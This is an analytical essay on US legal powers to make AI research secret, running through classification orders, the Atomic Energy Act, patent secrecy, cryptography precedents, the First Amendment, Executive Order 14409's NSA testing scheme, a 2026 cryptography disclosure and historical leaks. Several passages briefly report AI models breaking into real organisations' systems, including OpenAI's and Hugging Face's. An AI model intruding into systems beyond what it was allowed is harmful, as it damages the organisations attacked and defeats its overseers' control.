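Most classification in the United States rests on presidential orders, not statutes. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. The official classifying it must have the authority to do so, and must be able to describe the damage its release could do to national security. The information must fall into one of eight categories, and it must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it.

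AI research could easily meet most of these conditions. One category is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and another covers the development of weapons of mass destruction. But a company's own research usually doesn't meet the requirement that the government own or control the information. OpenAI's unpublished training methods belong to OpenAI, so no official can classify them under the order, however dangerous they are. President Carter's 1978 order made the rule explicit, according to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations. Officials could not classify a private developer's work until the government acquired "a proprietary interest" in it, unless the developer had used classified information.

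The boundary is less clear for companies that also work for the government. Obama's order requires contractors, licensees and grantees to protect anything they produce that they believe needs classifying. They must send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials could therefore classify a developer's work on a defence contract but not its commercial work, even if the same engineers used the same training method for both.

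The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition. A developer competing with a centralised project might complain that the government had classified a method to keep rivals out of the market, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce this rule in court.

President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189 sets a policy for fundamental research at universities and laboratories. The results are to remain unrestricted wherever possible, and when the research is federally funded, the government can restrict it only by classifying it, unless a statute provides otherwise. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research, so the directive protects an academic paper on interpretability but not a training recipe that a company keeps to itself. Because the directive is only a policy, a president could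 withdraw it.

### Restricted data and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception to the ownership rule. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material for energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who created the data or paid for the work. A physicist who worked out a weapon design at home from textbooks would have created restricted data, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an analysis of the legal risks of restricting AI, treats the act as the obvious precedent for a law on AI research.

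The act already covers a small part of AI research. If a company's model generated a weapon design, the design would apparently be restricted data, held on the company's own servers. But the act does not cover training methods, or research on hacking or pathogens.

Only one court has directly addressed the born-secret rule. In 1979 a magazine, The Progressive, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the freelance writer Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that the editors rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article without the restricted data. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He saw no plausible reason why public debate needed the technical details, and wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (MTSU's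 *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The ban lasted more than six months, until newspapers published the secret and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

The case settled little, because a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule. The government also had an unusually easy argument, because everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb does. Even so, the injunction failed in practice, since it could not stop other people from finding the same facts in the same open sources. AI methods would probably be even harder to contain, because far more people can test them.

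Punishing people after a leak is also difficult, because a trial may reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher cite the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom prosecutors accused in 2008 of passing roughly 150 documents to an Israeli contact. Some contained restricted data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of using the Atomic Energy Act.

### Patents and exports

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. The latest count is 6,543 orders in force, according to the video *Your patent sucks*, which also reports that 18 of the orders issued in fiscal 2025 were on private inventors. The count is consistent with the official figures compiled in Aftergood's *Invention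 Secrecy Activity*, which show 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them.

This power is broad, and courts have hardly tested it. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors can claim compensation, but they had made only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and the Defense Department had denied ten. *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* (Aftergood, 2007) reports that no private inventor had won a constitutional challenge by that year. Orders can also outlast their purpose. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

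The act's great weakness for AI is that it affects only people who apply for a patent. In 1950 a Navy lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of paint that kept ships' hulls clean and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application "tells the complete story". AI developers who keep their methods as trade secrets don't file that description, so they avoid the act, as do academics who publish a method without seeking a patent.

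Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research, so it can be harder to share a method with one foreign colleague than to publish it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

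### How the government tried to restrain cryptography

The closest precedent for AI is academic research in cryptography, the study of codes. The NSA largely had the field to itself until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles behind modern encryption. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA regarded their technique as classified, although it acknowledged that they had used no classified material.

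The following July, an engineers' society planning a conference on the subject received a letter warning that such papers might break the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, turned out to work for the NSA, though a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer concluded that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented publication. The lawyer thought export law might prevent it, but that a prosecution could fail on free-speech grounds. The lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented two students' work as well as his own, because the lawyer thought a court case would be harder on them, and the government took no action.

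The government has used its power over patents to keep inventions secret. In 1978 the patent office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The letter gave no justification and did not mention any way to appeal (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

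Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's new director, then tried to get a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but an internal NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival". He settled for asking researchers to cooperate. A study group of nine, including the NSA's general counsel, considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They recommended instead that authors send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, deletions or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

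By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. It still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might get through. The arrangement lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

The NSA also influenced research through grants. When the National Science Foundation funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in 1980, it required him to let the foundation review any results that might need classifying, and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days. But the NSA had earlier approved a grant proposal from Ron Rivest that was too general for the agency to spot the threat. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, the system that came to secure most encrypted internet traffic.

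Wallerstein doubted that the voluntary review of cryptography papers would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and few of those papers posed a problem. The NSA also understood the subject as well as the researchers did. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, and officials often know less about frontier models than the companies do. But only a handful of companies train such models, so voluntary review might be manageable if it covered only their work.

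Inman later said that encryption had spread more slowly than he expected and had done less damage to intelligence gathering than he feared. Looking back, he said, he would have wanted to know how quickly encryption could protect companies' information as well as the government's.

### How the First Amendment would apply to AI

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein used it to challenge a rule that required an export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as an academic project. The courts treated his source code, which people can read, as speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that a computer runs. Its ruling never became binding precedent.

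Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, though the protection may be weaker in a company than in a university. It probably does not protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody uses to express an idea to anyone else. If so, the government has the most legal power over weights, which a well-built site can guard fairly well, and the least over ideas, which leak in conversation.

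A law that classified AI research would run into the rule against prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Although the documents were classified, the government still needed a court order to block publication. To win such a case, it must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

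Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger would be enough, even a danger of extinction, and they wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The government has better evidence now, because models from several developers broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. But a judge would ask about the particular paper, and those break-ins do not prove that publishing a training method would surely lead to disaster. The government would have a stronger case against a paper that explained how to remove the safeguards from a widely available model that could help make a pandemic virus.

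Licensing the release of models is easier to defend. Courts can accept a licensing system that restricts speech if it has clear criteria, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government has to justify any refusal. The content of the rules matters too, as this summary of Mark and Scher's analysis shows:

| Design | What the government would need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing a research result | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Fails without hard evidence |
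| Licence to release weights or offer a model online | Clear criteria, prompt decisions, court review, the burden of proof | Survives |
| Release test that targets certain text, such as weapon instructions | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule ("strict scrutiny") | Difficult but possible |
| Release test that does not target particular content | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it ("intermediate scrutiny") | Survives |

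The best precedent for passing strict scrutiny is Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on support for designated terrorist groups, even when the support was training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Preventing AI-assisted biological weapons would fit that reasoning well, but some judges might find the risk of losing control over a model too abstract.

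Scher works at MIRI, which has long favoured secrecy in AI research, and the analysis calls both licensing and research classification sound policies, so its doubts about classification deserve particular weight. Its confidence in licensing is less well founded, because language models act largely by writing text, and a judge might decide that a test of their conduct also regulates speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

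A licensing requirement could keep a model off the market without stopping anyone from explaining how it works. No such requirement exists, and Executive Order 14409, on frontier models with dangerous hacking abilities, disclaims mandatory licensing.

### Four ways to move research to a government site

A contract is legally the safest way to make research secret. If an agency pays for an experiment, the result is information produced for the government, and officials can classify it. The agency could offer a company classified data or scarce computing power if its researchers work at the agency's site, follow its rules and sign nondisclosure agreements. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. But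 the company can refuse the contract, and is most likely to do so when the research is commercially valuable.

The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies, mainly to supply things. The president can put defence orders ahead of private contracts, allocate materials, services and facilities, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials, and demand information. Mark and Scher think a generous reading might let the government make cloud providers serve approved customers first. They do not think the act would let a president classify research or forbid the release of model weights, which hardly count as scarce because anyone can copy them. President Biden relied on the act for part of an executive order on AI, and nobody had challenged this in court by the time the order was revoked. Forcing a company to move its researchers into a government facility would go much further than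 that order did.

Courts have also become more sceptical of new uses for old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plants in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The court had already ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authority, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, which is a serious obstacle to calls to nationalise AI companies without paying.

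The government could solve the ownership problem by buying a developer, though at enormous cost. It could then classify the weights, code and research notes, but it is less clear that it would own what the researchers remember. It could require current staff to sign agreements to keep their jobs, but those who had already left would have signed nothing with the government, and published papers would remain public.

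Only new legislation could cover everyone, including academics and companies that want no government money. Congress could create an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act's "restricted data", but the category would be hard to define. The Act covers particular weapons and materials, whereas a method for training a dangerous model may also improve a translation program. A born-secret rule would presumably also require clearances for the people who already do the research, and many of them would wait months for legal access to their own work.

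The regulations would also take time. Ordinary procedure allows up to 90 days for White House review of a draft, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more days for a final review, or as much as eight months in total, not counting drafting. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process, and the law already exempts military matters and some emergencies from public comment. Congress could not exempt the rules from the First Amendment, so a ban on publishing would still have to pass the Pentagon Papers test.

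### Britain and China

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a British law on AI secrecy would face a lower constitutional barrier. Existing powers are narrower. The Patents Act 1977 lets officials restrict publication of a patent application that could harm national security or public safety. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or set conditions on takeovers, including those of AI companies, but neither act lets a minister simply declare a private laboratory's findings secret.

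China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology, and Chinese courts cannot overturn a law for violating free speech. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The Chinese government could probably make private AI research secret far more easily than the American government could. Yet it has let Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their best models.

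## What developers disclose to defence and intelligence agencies

American officials can rarely classify a company's own research, so they depend largely on what developers agree to tell them. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has provided for developers to show the government new models voluntarily. The year's most sensitive disclosure was of weaknesses that AI companies had found in the encryption that protects the internet, a subject the order does not mention.

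### What a developer can hand over

Disclosure can mean anything from a conversation about next year's research to a complete copy of a model.

| What the developer discloses | What it lets the agency do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model on its own computers, retrain it, remove its safeguards, study its internals | The developer cannot take the copy back, and thieves have another place to look |
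| Access to a running model | Question and test the model | The developer may see the questions and can cut off access |
| Test results | Judge a danger without running its own tests | The developer chose the tests |
| Training methods | Estimate what other developers, including foreign ones, could build | A method may fit on a page, so it leaks easily |
| Discoveries made with a model | Repair a weakness, or exploit it | The same knowledge serves both purposes |
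| Incident reports | Warn others and look for patterns | A detailed report may explain how to repeat the incident |
| Research plans | Prepare for a danger, or ask for a delay | Officials learn the company's strategy |

An intelligence agency has good reasons to prefer a copy of a model's weights to access through the developer's servers. If its analysts query the model on those servers, their questions may reveal which systems they want to break into. With the weights, they can run the model on a classified network and keep using it after a dispute with the developer. A developer might refuse to hand over the weights because it would lose any practical control over how the agency used the model.

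### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which sets out the arrangement for developers, required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The three agencies, of which CISA protects civilian government networks, also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon, or that resists its operators, would not be covered on those grounds.

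The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting CISA and several White House and Pentagon officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold or judges each model. Tech Policy Press interprets it as giving the director the final decision on individual models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order does not name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing body, which is part of NIST.

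A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The developer and the government then choose the partners together, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure and would get the model early to help secure their systems.

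If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, officials could have it from the beginning of September. A month is long enough to learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability, since Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems in under three days. It is much less likely to be enough to repair the flaws the model finds. The order also sets no minimum period between release to partners and release to the public.

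In return, the order promises developers "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it does not define them. The restriction on use may matter most because, depending on its terms, it could stop an agency that received a model for testing from using it to attack foreign networks. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law, such as the federal statute that makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority.

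Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite it as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not ban licensing, and they may still look for authority elsewhere or ask a company to wait. Ropes & Gray's title calls the arrangement voluntary "with mandatory implications", which seems fair because a company that wants government contracts, or early warning of foreign spies, may find it hard to refuse the NSA.

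The agencies had until 1 August, 60 days in all, to design the arrangement. A framework followed that month, but the White House withheld its contents. Outsiders therefore do not know whether developers hand over model weights or only provide access, what happens if testers find something alarming, or how the promised protections work.

The order's 30 days are counted back from a model's release, so the timetable also doesn't work if a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use. The developer could still show the model to the government, but the timetable would give it no reason to do so at any particular time.

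### Testing for nuclear knowledge

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration partly worked around the law that stops weapons experts from sharing what they know with company testers. From 2024 the agency's specialists tested Claude models in a secure setting, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff could use without seeing weapon secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

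In this case both sides disclosed something. The agency shared its judgement but no weapon designs, and Anthropic learned what a dangerous conversation looks like. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the test conversations were artificial and real ones vary far more. Real bomb-makers are also extremely rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in every million conversations, and somebody would have to check them.

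Nuclear weapons are also an unusually easy subject for companies and governments to cooperate on. The government has nearly all the expertise, and a company loses little business by refusing to discuss bomb design. Hacking is harder, because companies may know as much about it as officials do, and customers pay for the same skills to secure their own software.

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access, but it is a civilian body within the government's science and technology department. A company might disclose more readily to it than to an agency that also conducts cyberattacks, although the institute has links with the intelligence agencies and so is not fully separate from them.

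### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA can use a flaw in common software for both of its jobs, spying and defence. Its analysts can exploit the flaw only while the manufacturer does not know about it, but its defenders need the manufacturer to fix it. A developer that gives the agency a model able to find such flaws cannot easily tell which job the agency will use it for.

The NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes only defensive work by its AI security office, which promotes secure AI within national security systems and among defence contractors. The description does not cover hospitals, banks or private citizens, although they use much of the same software.

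Under rules the government published in 2017, officials from about ten departments and agencies decide what to do with flaws it discovers, weighing the benefit of exploiting a flaw against the danger of leaving it unrepaired. The NSA provides the secretariat. The rules exempt information that the government holds under some agreements with partners, including nondisclosure agreements. The confidentiality that Executive Order 14409 promises developers might therefore keep some flaws out of this review, depending on how officials wrote the terms.

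The order does strengthen defence elsewhere by creating an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which the government and companies cooperate to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the NSA among the four bodies responsible for setting it up by 2 July 2026. The Treasury leads, so the NSA does not decide alone whether to repair a flaw.

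In the 1970s, both motives affected IBM's design of the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used for decades. IBM's researchers discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed the cipher to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret. Other designers went on building ciphers without knowing about the attack until academics rediscovered it around 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the story in 1994. The NSA also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough, and by 1998 a private group could break the cipher by trying every key.

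The Federation of American Scientists makes a related criticism of the 2026 order, that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. Setting the threshold too low would give the agency early access to more models that are useful for its own operations. Nobody outside the arrangement can check whether the agency has misjudged a model, because the test is classified.

It is reasonable to keep the test secret. If the NSA published the questions, they would soon turn up in training data, and a high score would no longer mean much. A good hacking test is also close to a catalogue of attacks, and may include unpatched flaws. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. These arguments justify hiding the questions much better than hiding everything else. Without helping hackers, the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests,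 the number of models it has assessed and the number it found to be covered.

The obvious remedy for the Federation's complaint is to divide the work. The NSA could write the questions while cleared staff at CAISI ran the test and judged the models, or a developer could appeal to a panel that the agency did not control. The voluntary scheme for cryptography papers in the 1980s included a similar panel. Either version would cost money, and CAISI's budget is about $10 million. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models properly.

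### The encryption episode

In July 2026 Anthropic openly published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody yet used. VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, reports that private conversations about a more serious finding began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, so a faster way to solve one of them could expose everything that relies on it.

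The government then asked the companies to pause. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the New York Times' account, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and confine anything further to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had held off on such work since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did.

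The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), from a small news site, quotes two official notices from that day. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use, but found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive ...". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a weakness can be serious without being usable yet, but they were a confusing way to announce the discoveries.

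Both notices were meant to speed the move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, presumably to read them once they can. Some equipment on sale today may also be impossible to secure later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that researchers expect the attacks to improve. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla accelerated their own changes.

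Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic explained themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They were also making it harder for their models, including internal ones, to help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

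The statement did not name the affected algorithms or mention a pause. It defended the research on the grounds that cryptographers learn to trust a system by trying to break it, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Because the companies had coordinated the statement with the government, this defence reads like a polite objection.

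On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the government tried and failed to control its spread in the 1990s. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the principle, saying the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

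The security argument for some restriction is strong. A mathematical weakness may take only a few pages to describe, so it is as hard to guard as an algorithmic secret. Intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work and use it.

The objections are mostly about delay and the exclusion of foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography, which nobody has shown, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead. Waiting for Top Secret clearances could take even longer. Many of the companies' experts are foreign, and some non-American cryptographers feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

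Officials cannot normally classify a company's own discovery. But they might be able to classify it, without a new law, if the company agreed to do the work on a government contract or in a team under NSA direction.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports similar opposition from large companies and independent experts. Soghoian is probably right that a monopoly can't be permanent, but a one-year delay could still be valuable if banks, hospitals and governments used it to replace their encryption. The public warning matters more than the pause for getting them to do that, but foreign researchers also learned from it that there was something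 to find.

The episode is a better test of the NSA's conflict between spying and defence than any organisation chart, because a code-breaking agency would want to keep a weakness in common encryption secret. The NSA chose to warn people to abandon the affected systems, which will eventually make the discovery useless for spying. This suggests that the agency's defensive side had considerable influence. The NSA could still use the weakness against foreign targets that are slow to change, and it could have delayed the warning. VandeHei writes that the companies' reports prompted the NSA to issue the warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

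### Did the government reject models?

VandeHei claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it.

If VandeHei is right, the government has been privately doing something close to what the order said it did not authorise. But his claim is hard to assess. He does not name the models, companies or officials, and he attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole, not expressly to the NSA. "Rejected" could mean that officials asked a company not to release a model, that they advised against a particular group of partners, or that an agency declined to use the model. A company may also have agreed so readily that no order was needed.

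The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". In the same statement, it said it was helping companies protect their models, research and people from foreign spies so that they could develop technology "at full speed" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act already provides for such help. The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Reuters reported that day that the NSA did not immediately answer further questions (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*).

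The denial and the reports can both be true, since an agency might pause one line of research without thinking it had slowed technology in general. The claim about rejected models still rests on a single report, because neither Lotz nor Reuters supplied further evidence. The pause is much better supported, since several news organisations reported it from their own sources.

Secrecy about rejections causes practical problems even for people who want the government to stop dangerous releases. If a company withdraws a model after a quiet request, the public may believe the company acted on its own judgement. Other developers do not learn what was wrong with the model and may build the same thing. A company that thinks officials made a mistake can hardly complain in public, because it would have to describe the danger.

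### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new government body for advanced AI. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. The force plans to receive reports of AI incidents.

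Incident reports would cover what a model has already done inside a company, which Executive Order 14409 does not. The order deals with what a model can do before its release. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face about eight weeks after one of its models first exploited the flaw that led to it. With an earlier report, somebody outside the company might have connected the warning signs.

However, much of the benefit of that disclosure came from its being public, which prompted other developers to check their own tests. If OpenAI had reported only to an intelligence official, those checks would have depended on the official passing on the warning. The force could pass on such warnings by circulating a short account of each failure without the technical details. It would also have to decide whether a report could count against the company that made it. Developers will report minor failures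 more readily if they do not expect punishment, but a promise of complete immunity would also protect careless developers.

### Disputes over use

Disclosure also depends on trust about how the military will use a model, and in 2026 that trust broke down between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with AI-enabled surveillance. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for illegal surveillance, and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

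The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that might let an adversary into military systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

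The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology while the Pentagon, its parent department, called the company a risk. CryptoRank's *NSA Spies Exploit Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite Pentagon’s Explosive Feud* (2026), a summary of Axios' reporting in April, says that the agency used Mythos Preview to search for weaknesses in software and networks. Only about 40 organisations had access to the model.

In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute. A separate controversy arose that month over a reported breach of the NSA with the help of Anthropic's AI. Xcitium's *What the Reported NSA Breach Reveals About the Growing Role of AI*, a security vendor's blog post, says that the scope of the work was in dispute. Anthropic described it as software analysis and a search for vulnerabilities, not an attack that the AI carried out from start to finish. It is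 unclear whether this controversy was connected to the loss of access.

The dispute shows why the form of disclosure matters. While Anthropic supplies access on its own terms, it can refuse certain uses, and the government can lose a tool it relies on. If Anthropic handed over the weights, the agency could keep using the model during a dispute, but Anthropic could enforce its two exceptions only in court. It would first have to discover a breach, which the secrecy of the work would make very difficult.

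The quarrel could also affect the order's voluntary framework. The NSA's director, who decides which models are covered, reports to the defence secretary who tried to exclude Anthropic from military supply chains. There is no evidence that this has affected any decision about a model. But a developer in a contract dispute with the Pentagon has a reason to tell the NSA as little as possible, and may do so when its newest model most needs outside testing.

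## How well secret government sites have prevented leaks and accidents

A developer that gives its model weights to an intelligence agency, or moves its research to a guarded site, trusts the government to keep secrets better than a company can and to run dangerous work at least as safely. Governments have run secret scientific sites for more than eighty years and have had serious leaks and serious accidents. Officials seldom discovered the best-known leaks through the sites' own safeguards.

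| Leak | Time before officials knew | How they found out |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, Los Alamos | About eight years | Codebreakers read Soviet cables |
| Theodore Hall, Los Alamos | More than five years | Codebreakers read Soviet cables |
| Oscar Seborer, Los Alamos | About ten years | An informant among American communists |
| NSA hacking tools | Unknown, perhaps three years | The holders advertised them online |
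| CIA hacking tools | About a year | WikiLeaks announced that it had them |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | More than a year | Secret documents spread online |

### The spies at Los Alamos

In December 1945 the US Army called the Manhattan Project "more drastically guarded" than any other secret war development, according to the New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014). Los Alamos had fences, mail censors and coloured badges that showed each person's clearance level. The project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. When several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the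 sermons to a Bible college's pamphlet.

Security officers missed the spy Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how he got a British security clearance in 1941. MI5, the domestic security service, had concerns, but the clearance was granted after the physicist who recruited him vouched for him. Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence later that year. When he joined the Manhattan Project, the Americans accepted his British clearance.

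After the war Fuchs moved to Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where the security officer began to doubt him. MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets. It intercepted his mail and telephone calls in 1949 and again found nothing incriminating, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. By then it knew about him only because American codebreakers in the Venona project had deciphered Soviet reports of his meetings. He confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year sentence.

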